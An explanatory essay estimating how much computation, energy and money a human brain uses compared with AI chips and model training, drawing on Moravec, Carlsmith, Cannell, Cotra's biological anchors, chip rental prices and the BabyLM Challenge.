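Sandberg calculated that, because computers in use at the time averaged about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, 10 terawatts implies 4 × 10^20 operations a second. That is more than most estimates for the brain, and 400,000 times the 10^15 that the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, considers more likely than not to be enough. The average included many old and inefficient machines. At the B200's rated efficiency, even Krauss's 4 × 10^20 operations a second would take about 180 megawatts.

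### Chips modeled on neurons

Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, thought chips wasted energy because of how designers used them. In a 1990 paper, "Neuromorphic Electronic Systems", he estimated that a brain uses 10^-16 joules per operation and a microprocessor 10^-7, a billion times as much. He expected digital chips to improve only to about 10^-9. Switching one transistor took far less energy than a whole operation, but each operation switched about 10,000 of them, and the wires between them used more energy than the transistors did.

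Mead proposed using the physics of the circuit to do arithmetic. Two currents that meet in a wire add up without logic gates, and at low voltages the current through a transistor depends exponentially on voltage, much as it does in the channels of a nerve membrane. Because analog parts vary, the circuits would have to adjust themselves, as nervous systems do. He expected such systems to use about 10,000 times less power than comparable digital ones.

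Mead was right about the wires, but both figures in his comparison have changed. The B200 uses over 2,000 times less energy per operation than the minimum he gave for digital chips, and a synaptic event uses about 200 times as much energy as he assumed when all of the brain's energy use is included. The old numbers still stayed in use for years. Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, reports a claim by the bioengineer Kwabena Boahen that a computer as powerful as the brain would need a gigawatt to perform 10^16 operations a second. That works out at 10^-7 joules per operation, the same figure Mead gave 16 years earlier.

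Most neuromorphic chips today are digital, but they keep memory beside the processing units and do work only when a signal arrives. Two experiments from 2025 compared one such chip, Intel's Loihi 2, with a small GPU (a graphics processor, the usual type of AI chip) designed for portable devices. Pierro and colleagues reported in "Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity" that Loihi 2 used 149 times less energy than the GPU to remove noise from live audio. However, they had removed most of the connections from the network on Loihi 2, while the GPU ran a full one, so the chip's design explains only part of the saving.

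The saving was much smaller for language. Abreu and colleagues, in "Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2", adapted a model with 370 million parameters to the chip. In preliminary results, it used half the energy of conventional language models on the GPU and ran at up to three times their speed. The adapted model is tiny by current standards, and larger ones have to be spread over many chips. "Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems" (2013) warned that the power budget of such systems must cover memory access and communication between neurons as well as computation.

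Tonielli and colleagues recently simulated a small brain-like network that alternated between waking and a sleep-like state. After the sleep-like state, the network classified images more accurately and, by their estimate, used less energy. They estimated the ATP that living cells would use, and nobody has measured a saving on a chip.

### Is the brain close to the limit?

Cannell's essay was mainly about how much computers could improve on the brain. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Cannell replied that useful computation needs far more energy than Landauer's formula implies, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the real minimum for its size.

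He starts with the energy needed for a reliable bit, which he puts at up to one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. He treats a wire as a chain of segments a nanometer long, each of which needs about that much energy to pass a bit along. This gives 0.1 picojoules per millimeter, close to what engineers measure in real chips, and about 1 watt for all the wiring in a brain. For synapses, he assumes that each event is an analog multiplication with 8-bit precision. A signal that precise needs about 100,000 charged particles to stand out from random noise, which works out to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. He puts the brain's actual power use at 10 watts, so he sees little room for savings.

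On this view, the brain is slow because running faster would take much more energy. Cannell calculates that an equivalent machine with the same kind of synapses would also need about 10 watts at the brain's speed, and about 10 megawatts at a million times that speed.

In 2023 *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputed the energy part of this argument, which led to a long exchange. The strongest objection concerns wires. Moving a bit erases nothing, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for it. Cannell's model matches real chips at 0.7 volts, but so does the ordinary capacitance formula, which gives the same 0.1 picojoules per millimeter. At 0.1 volts, the formula gives 0.002 picojoules, while Cannell's model gives 0.01. The energy a wire uses therefore depends on its design, and a smaller machine would also need shorter wires.

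Critics also doubted that synapses perform precise multiplications. Cannell's estimate depends heavily on their precision, because each extra bit takes about four times as many particles. He cites measurements that put synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at around 5 bits, which lowers the minimum by a factor of 64. Thinking also might not need so many synaptic events, even if each one were efficient, since engineers can often remove much of an artificial network without changing what it does.

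Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which erase information as they go, and accepted that more exotic machines could eventually do better. He thereby conceded most of the dispute about thermodynamics. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), also considered it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. He pointed out that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

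Nobody knows how many bits the brain has to erase, so it is hard to estimate how far it is from the limit. Sandberg cites a simple neural model that loses about one bit per pulse. At 100 billion pulses a second, Landauer's limit would then be 3 × 10^-10 watts, about 70 billion times less than the brain uses. But if each synapse had to perform the 1.2 million operations a second of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and erase one bit in each, the brain would be within a factor of seven of the limit. The second calculation probably measures the inefficiency of the equations, because a membrane can carry a current without solving them.

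### What the physics rules out

Cannell's view of conventional chips is better supported, since they can't become a million times as efficient. Ho and colleagues multiplied the lowest plausible energy per switch by the 30 to 3,000 switches that a 4-bit operation might need, then added the energy needed to charge the wires. Their central estimate is that chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. The B200 is already more efficient than the H100, which leaves a factor of about 130. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips will reach that limit in about 19 years.

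A multiplication and an addition at 16 bits would then take about 7 × 10^-15 joules, a third of the energy of a synaptic event. The physics of silicon therefore doesn't prevent chips from being as efficient as brains. But the estimate largely leaves out memory, so designers would also have to store numbers close to where the chip uses them, as brains do.

Some ways of building a mind would take so much energy that they are impractical on conventional chips. Stiefel and Coggan's cell-by-cell simulation of a single brain would need 32 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors, even on hardware 10,000 times as efficient. But no law of physics implies that a mind needs that much biological detail.

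The electricity cost of simulating a brain depends heavily on how much detail the simulation needs. If a multiplication and an addition can replace each synaptic event, a B200 running at its rated efficiency does the work of a 20-watt brain on about 900 watts, which costs 13 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fetching every number from memory each time raises this to about $12 an hour, and solving the Hodgkin–Huxley equations at every synapse raises it to $79,000 an hour. At the low end, the chips cost far more than the power. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, a tenth of its $30,000 price.

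## What brain-scale computing would cost

Brain-scale computing means hardware that performs as many useful operations per second as a human brain. Its price depends mainly on how many chips it needs, since a chip costs far more than the electricity it uses. The brain's rate can't be measured directly, because nobody knows which events in a brain count as useful operations. Estimates differ by a factor of more than a billion.

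### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on a part of the nervous system whose job engineers had already programmed computers to do. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends signals to the brain along about a million fibers, each of which reports edges or motion in one patch of the image. He took it to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

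1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

The weakest step is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of volume gives only 10^12 instructions a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that an earlier estimate by neuron count came to 10^13. A later version, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, scales by weight. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, and he again rounded the result to 10^14.

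Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate equally well.

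He argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in power every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. From this trend, he expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions a second before 2030.

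### How the forecast turned out

Moravec's prediction was close on speed and price. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and can perform about 10^14 operations a second on 32-bit numbers. After inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025. The list price doesn't include the rest of the computer, and shops have often charged more for the card.

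The match depends on counting the graphics card's arithmetic operations as instructions. A desktop's main processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, executes 3.2 × 10^11 instructions a second, about 1/300 of the target. The graphics card is probably the fairer comparison, because detecting edges is mostly simple arithmetic that a computer can do in parallel.

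Moravec's forecast for memory was much too optimistic. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected memory to keep pace with speed, as it had throughout the history of computing. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that amount.

The $1,000 threshold was also too strict. Someone who earns $40 an hour makes $1,000 in 25 hours, so a machine that could fully replace that person would be worth buying at a far higher price. Without waiting for cheap hardware, companies have built data centers costing billions of dollars to run models that do work many people can do, such as writing text and computer code. Each data center serves many users at once, whereas Moravec had pictured a supercomputer replacing one person.

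### Carlsmith's four methods

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), published by Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report. He looked for an amount of computing that would be enough to do what a brain does, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, since that many bricks are enough to build the bridge but fewer might do.

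The method Carlsmith trusts most is to add up the operations needed to imitate the signals between cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 pulses a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. Higher rates are hard to reconcile with the brain's energy supply. One estimate he cites is that an average of 1.8 pulses a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. A computer can imitate the simplest kind of synaptic event with one addition, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case the details matter, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar number of operations. He expects learning to fit within the same range, and he doubts that slower chemical signals add much.

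Another method extends Moravec's approach of scaling up from a part of the brain whose function computers can approximate. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina adapts to changes in light and anticipates movement. Recent neural networks that predict its output use 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 operations a second, though Carlsmith suspects that the networks use far more computing than the task requires.

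He also made an estimate from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that classifies images, needs about 10^10 operations a second to process ten images a second. In his middle case, matching human performance takes 100 times as many operations, and the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second for the whole brain. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary he published the same month, he calls his values for these two factors "very made-up".

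The physical method divides the brain's 20 watts by Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. By this calculation, the brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, a computer using the same power could do no more than that many operations a second. The brain might compute without erasing a bit in each operation, so Carlsmith does not treat the figure as a strict ceiling.

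The last method estimates the brain's computing power from how much information it moves. The AI researcher Paul Christiano loosely judged that the brain communicates internally no better than Nvidia's V100, a chip that performs about 10^14 operations a second. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers, which perform 500 to 600 operations for each signal they can pass along a connection, and arrived at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith did not check either estimate in detail.

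| Method | Operations a second for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Imitating signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up neural networks of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up image classifiers | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Landauer's limit at 20 watts | at most 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | 10^14 or less (Christiano); 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 (AI Impacts) |

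Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. The experts he consulted disagreed with one another, and he warned that the way he found them may have favored people who expect low numbers. Coefficient Giving has since added a notice that some of the report's content may be outdated, but the figures have not changed since 2020.

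### The price per hour

Carlsmith's estimates can easily be converted into a rental price. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for synapses. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, the B200 chip can perform at most 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. (Nvidia advertises twice that rate, which the chip reaches only when half of the numbers it multiplies are zeros.) If a program achieves a third of the 4.5 × 10^15 peak, which is realistic for a large, well-tuned job, one B200 delivers 1.5 × 10^15 useful operations a second.

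Rents vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $7.99 an hour for a B200 in November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $3.68, a weighted average of prices from cloud companies and GPU marketplaces. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists $12.36 for chips reserved in advance.

| Operations a second | B200s needed | Cost per hour at $3.68 | At $7.99 | At $12.36 |
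|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.007 | $0.02 | $0.05 | $0.08 |
| 10^15 | 0.67 | $2.45 | $5.33 | $8.24 |
| 10^17 | 67 | $245 | $533 | $824 |

At the median rent and Carlsmith's central estimate, brain-scale computing costs $5.33 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. A wage of $40 an hour would pay for 7.5 × 10^15 operations a second. The bottom of Carlsmith's range would cost a tiny fraction of that $40 wage, and the top would cost 13 times the wage.

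The cost depends heavily on how much of the chip's peak rate the program achieves. At 1 percent of peak, 10^15 operations a second cost $178 an hour. A program can run this far below peak when the chip handles one request at a time and spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory.

The table also leaves out storage. According to SemiAnalysis, a B200 has 180 gigabytes of usable memory, so holding Moravec's 100 terabytes takes 556 of them, at about $4,400 an hour. For a single artificial mind, memory would cost far more than arithmetic. But the same 556 chips can perform about 8.3 × 10^17 operations a second, enough for 830 minds at 10^15 each. If all 830 are copies sharing one set of stored connection strengths, the cost per mind falls back to $5.33 an hour. Most of that saving disappears if each copy changes its own connections as it learns, because they can then no longer share the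 memory.

The hardware has become cheaper since 2020, when Carlsmith put the price of a V100 at about $10,000. At that price, 10^15 operations a second cost $100,000. A B200 at $40,000 brings this down to about $18,000, even with 16-bit numbers.

Rents have not fallen as steadily as Moravec's trend would suggest. SemiAnalysis' index for the older H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, but by then on-demand H100s had sold out. Sarı found that the median rent for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The mix of chips on offer changed over that time, so the rent for any particular chip may not have more than doubled.

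### A deep network for one neuron

A study of a single neuron poses the most serious challenge to the low estimates. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020, published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the cortex. Each network received the same synaptic signals as the model neuron and had to predict its voltage and the timing of its pulses to the millisecond. An accurate match took seven layers of 128 units each. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research center where the three work, says the task requires 600 to 900 of the simple artificial neurons that most networks use.

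Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make inputs interact because their response to a signal depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed these receptors' currents from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions to simulate one neuron for a millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 operations a second. Carlsmith multiplied this by 10^11 neurons to get 2 × 10^21 operations a second for a whole brain, two million times his central estimate. The chips would cost about $11 million an hour at the median rent.

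That total is almost certainly too high. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each. Counting only the cortex brings the figure down to 3 × 10^20. The researchers thought a smaller network might work, and they released their data so that others could look for one. Spieler and colleagues found one in "The ELM Neuron" (2023). It matched the same model neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with millions in the original network. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the cortex needs about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. That is three times the top of Carlsmith's main range and costs about $1,700 an hour.

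The shape of a neuron gives another reason to expect lower numbers. Its inputs arrive on dendrites, which branch like a tree, and each branch can process its own inputs before passing on a result. In Carlsmith's example, adding a neuron's 1,000 inputs and computing whether it fires takes 1,010 operations, ten of them for the firing step. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with a similar step, raises the total only to 1,120. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so the extra work is limited. But if a computer has to update every branch each millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived, Carlsmith estimates that 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise his budget by a similar factor.

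Predicting what a neuron will do may take more computation than doing its job. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Estimating a chip's computing power by simulating its parts would also give a figure that is far too high. Updating each of a B200's 208 billion transistors in every clock cycle would take at least 4 × 10^20 operations a second, about 180,000 times as many 16-bit operations as the chip itself performs. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing neurons directly by training a living pyramidal cell to do something that only a network of this size can do, such as recognize handwritten digits. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that a single neuron could.

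### What a language model uses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so a token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. At 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone talks, the model performs about 3.7 × 10^12 operations a second.

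This is about a third of the low end of Carlsmith's main range and about 1/270 of his central estimate. The computing costs about 2 cents an hour if a B200 runs at a third of its peak rate, and about 66 cents an hour if it runs at 1 percent of peak.

The leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their strongest models. But even a model that used a trillion parameters per token and wrote 100 tokens a second would need 2 × 10^14 operations a second, a fifth of Carlsmith's central estimate.

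Some uses take more computation. Comparing each token with all the earlier ones adds work that grows with the length of the text. A model also performs more operations per second when reading than when writing, because it can process many tokens at once. If DeepSeek-R1 reads a 10,000-token document in one second, it performs at least 7.4 × 10^14 operations, close to the central estimate for a brain. A company can also run hundreds of copies on the same problem.

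The comparison is uneven because a brain also sees, controls a body and keeps learning while it works. Still, it counts against Stiefel and Coggan's claim that equal intelligence requires equal computation. A model that can write programs, translate and answer questions on thousands of subjects appears to use less computing than a brain, unless the brain needs less than Carlsmith's lowest figures. How far this weakens their claim depends on how well such models handle unfamiliar work.

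### Why hardware does not settle the matter

A machine may not need brain-scale hardware. Evolution had to build brains from cells, within tight limits on energy and space, and could not start again with a new design. Carlsmith thinks this leaves room for more efficient methods. A slower computer could also do the work if it had enough memory. At 10^13 operations a second, it could run a program designed for 10^15 at a hundredth of the speed. Each hour of thought would take 100 hours but would still cost $5.33 at the same price per operation.

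Brain-scale hardware is also not enough by itself. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10^15 operations a second in 2008, ten times Moravec's estimate for a brain, but no program then available could have used it to hold a general conversation. Moravec blamed the slow progress of AI before 1990 on computers that had stayed at about a million instructions a second. Slow hardware may explain the early failures, but it can't explain the further delay of a decade or more after machines like Roadrunner became available.

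The roundworm *C. elegans* is a clearer case, because it has only 302 neurons. Simulating them all at a million operations a second each, enough for a fairly detailed electrical model, takes about 3 × 10^8 operations a second. A single B200 can perform several million times that many. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its nervous system's behavior. The researchers lacked measurements of how the neurons work, and they could not get those from faster chips.

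AI developers avoid this problem by training networks on examples instead of copying neurons, but training a network takes far more computing than using it once. ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

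## The cost of acquiring general abilities

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take to program a machine for the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought computers were already fast enough to play well and would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, but the program still had to be written. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing.

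His arithmetic is right if the workers took few days off. A billion digits at a thousand a day is a million working days, or about 333 days a year for each of the sixty workers over fifty years. At $40 an hour and eight hours a day, their wages would come to $320 million.

Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed teaching the machine instead. Programmers would write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He guessed that the education would take about as much work as educating a human child. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later argued similarly for giving a robot an infancy. Since the first child program would probably learn badly, the experimenter would have to try others. Turing compared this search to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped the search would be faster than evolution, because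 an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it, while mutations are random.

Modern AI developers work in much this way, and could hardly have written their models by hand. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, take up 5.4 × 10^12 binary digits. Writing that many at Turing's pace would take about 16 million years of work and cost $1.7 trillion in wages. A handwritten program with the same abilities might be much shorter, but nobody has managed to write one.

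### Evolution and upbringing

People also get their abilities in two stages: evolution produced a brain that can learn, and each person then learns from experience. The first stage took hundreds of millions of years, in which animals lived, competed and died. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-R1's parameters. Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from experience, although the genome may encode a very good way of learning from it.

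A buyer can ignore evolution because nobody has to repeat it, but evolution may be the largest part of the cost of producing a general-purpose mind from scratch.

The energy used to raise a person is easier to calculate. Over 20 years, a brain that uses 20 watts consumes 3.5 megawatt-hours, and a body that uses 100 watts consumes 17.5. The figure for the body is somewhat high, since children are smaller than adults, but it covers only food and leaves out other uses of energy, such as heating houses and driving cars. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, the United States uses 94 × 10^15 British thermal units of energy a year and has 340 million people. That is 81 megawatt-hours per person a year, or about 1,600 over 20 years, more than 90 times the energy in the food.

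The US Department of Agriculture estimated in 2017 that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 to raise a child born in 2015 through age 17, or about $318,000 in 2025 prices. Taxpayers also spend roughly $16,500 per pupil a year on American public schools, which adds about $215,000 over 13 years. The total of around $530,000 excludes college and the parents' unpaid time.

### The bill for one model

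Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is one of the few recent large models with a detailed published estimate of the resources used in training. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million chip-hours on 700-watt H100s. Other equipment in the data center roughly doubles the power, cooling and power conversion add a fifth, and average power during training is about three quarters of the peak. This gives a total energy use of 310 gigawatt-hours. At about $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $490 million.

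These figures are uncertain because they rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide, about half of Epoch AI's figure.

| What counts as raising one person | Amount | People raised for the cost of Grok 4's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used by the brain | 3.5 MWh | 89,000 |
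| Energy used by the body | 17.5 MWh | 18,000 |
| All energy an average American uses | 1,600 MWh | 190 |
| Money for upbringing and public school | $530,000 | 920 |

The ratio of the model's energy use to a person's is about a hundred times higher if we count only the person's food than if we count all the energy an American uses. The third row still understates the ratio a little, because it compares electricity with energy of all kinds, and power plants burn two or three units of fuel for each unit of electricity they deliver.

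The estimate also covers only the final training run, which corresponds to the education in Turing's proposal. Before that run, a company pays for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for models that it never releases. Most of this earlier spending corresponds to Turing's search for a good child machine. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research and development computing costs that went to final runs at three companies. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. If xAI's share was in the same range, the computing used to develop Grok 4 cost between $2.2 billion and $5.1 billion.

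Salaries and payments for data are additional costs. The price of renting chips includes part of the cost of making them, but the 310 gigawatt-hours do not include the energy used in the chip factories.

A capable model can also cost far less. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, the model it used to make R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $5.6 million, or about the cost of raising 11 Americans. DeepSeek noted that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. The company could also learn from what larger companies had already found to work.

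### Altman's comparison

In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered critics of AI's energy use by comparing it with the energy people use. The Indian Express' *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026) reports that he called it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said. He counted 20 years of life, the food eaten in that time and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer the same question, and that AI had probably already caught up.

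He is probably right on that narrower point for short written answers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to respond to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A human body uses that much in 22 seconds and a brain in 108 seconds, and few people can write a useful reply that fast. Models that reason at length or work as agents use much more energy, so the result does not apply to every kind of task.

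The comparison also depends on counting all the energy the person's body uses. People eat whether or not anyone asks them a question, and hard thinking takes an extra watt, so 0.6 watt-hours is enough for 36 minutes of it. By this measure, the person often uses less energy than the chatbot. The whole body's energy is the right figure only if the alternative to using the chatbot is for an additional person to exist.

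Altman also counts the energy used by past generations, which is harder to defend. If 100 billion people lived for 30 years each on 100 watts, they used 2.6 × 10^12 megawatt-hours, more than 8 million times as much as Grok 4's final run. That is about 320 megawatt-hours for each of the 8 billion people alive today. But language models learn from what people have written, so they depend on the same ancestors, and anyone who counts the ancestors' energy for a person has to count it for a model too.

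Others objected to the difference in scale. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI CEO'su Altman'ın yapay zeka açıklaması tepki çekti* (2026) quotes a social media user who said that comparing 20 years of a person's meals with a data center was like comparing a candle with a steel mill. The analogy is fair for one person and one model, as the table shows, but one model can serve far more people than one worker can.

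Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, rejected equating a technology with a human being, according to HWSW's *Altman*. His objection was moral, but the comparison also raises an accounting problem. A company trains a model only to use it, whereas parents do not raise children to get questions answered, and most of their spending supports the child's life. Charging the full cost of an upbringing to the adult's later work therefore overstates the cost of that work.

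### Words heard and tokens read

Part of the cost of training a model comes from the amount of text it is trained on. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, which adds up to 40 to 140 million by age 20. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 80,000 to 280,000 times as many.

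Since 2023, an annual competition called the BabyLM Challenge has tested what language models can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a harder version. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the first round's winning methods outscored Llama 2 on the organizers' tests, although Meta had trained Llama 2 on far more text.

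The latest published results, in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), are more mixed. One test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one. Some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On tests of language understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another, all of them scored below both Llama and people. The previous year's winning design averaged 57.3 on the language tasks after training on 10 million words and 63.0 after 100 million. No new entry in the 100-million-word competition matched 63.0.

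Charpentier and colleagues also ran into a limit that matters more for general-purpose work. They had hoped to test the models by giving them tasks in a prompt, without further training, but so little data did not reliably produce the ability to learn from a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower number is about 13 times as many words as the most talked-to 20-year-old has heard. A language model is general-purpose in large part because it can pick up an unfamiliar task from a few instructions, and current methods do not reliably produce that ability from a childhood's worth of text.

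In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) argue that even the successful models learn less like children than their results suggest. Most of the models they reviewed read the same text between 3 and 10 times, while a child hears it once. The text is often unlike what children hear, and speech to children made up only about 10 percent of one winner's training data. Even with these advantages, the models generally scored below people on grammar. Presenting simple sentences before complex ones, as parents tend to do, has not consistently helped.

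Children may need fewer words because they can also see, although blind children learn to speak too. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as proof that education needs only some means of communication between teacher and pupil. If a million fibers lead from each eye, as Moravec says, and each carries ten bits a second, a sighted child who is awake 16 hours a day receives about 2 × 10^14 bytes through the eyes by the age of four, compared with about 6 × 10^13 bytes in DeepSeek-V3's training text. But much of that visual data is repetitive. Adding pictures did not help the BabyLM models, though the organizers think the way they supplied the images may be partly to blame.

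The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children could not learn grammar from so little evidence unless they were born with constraints on what a grammar can be. If he is right, evolution supplies part of what each child knows about grammar. The BabyLM results do not settle this, because a better learning method might also close the gap between language models and children.

Inefficient learning matters less to a developer's budget than the ratio suggests. DeepSeek's final training run cost about 38 cents per million tokens. At that rate, processing as many words as a person hears in 20 years costs about $70. The inefficiency becomes expensive when people have to write new examples. If an expert paid $40 an hour needs 15 minutes to write each one, a million examples cost $10 million.

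### Biology as a forecast of training cost

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the two stages of human learning to forecast how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For her "lifetime anchor", she assumed that training takes as much computing as one person's brain performs while they grow up. At 10^15 operations a second for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, this comes to 10^24 operations.

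Her "evolution anchor" assumes that developers must repeat the work of natural selection. She estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment together performed about 10^25 operations a second, or roughly 10^41 operations over about a billion years.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which works out to about $10^-18 per operation. At that price, the computation in the lifetime anchor would cost $1 million and that in the evolution anchor $10^23, nearly a billion times the world's annual economic output. If general intelligence required $10^23 of computation, the cost argument would be right for the foreseeable future.

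Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a probability of 5 percent and the evolution anchor 10 percent. She put most of the rest on estimates in between, which were based on the size of the brain or the genome and on how much data artificial networks of various sizes need. Allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets, she estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she changed that date to about 2040, partly because she now thought that training on short tasks, such as predicting the next word, might be enough.

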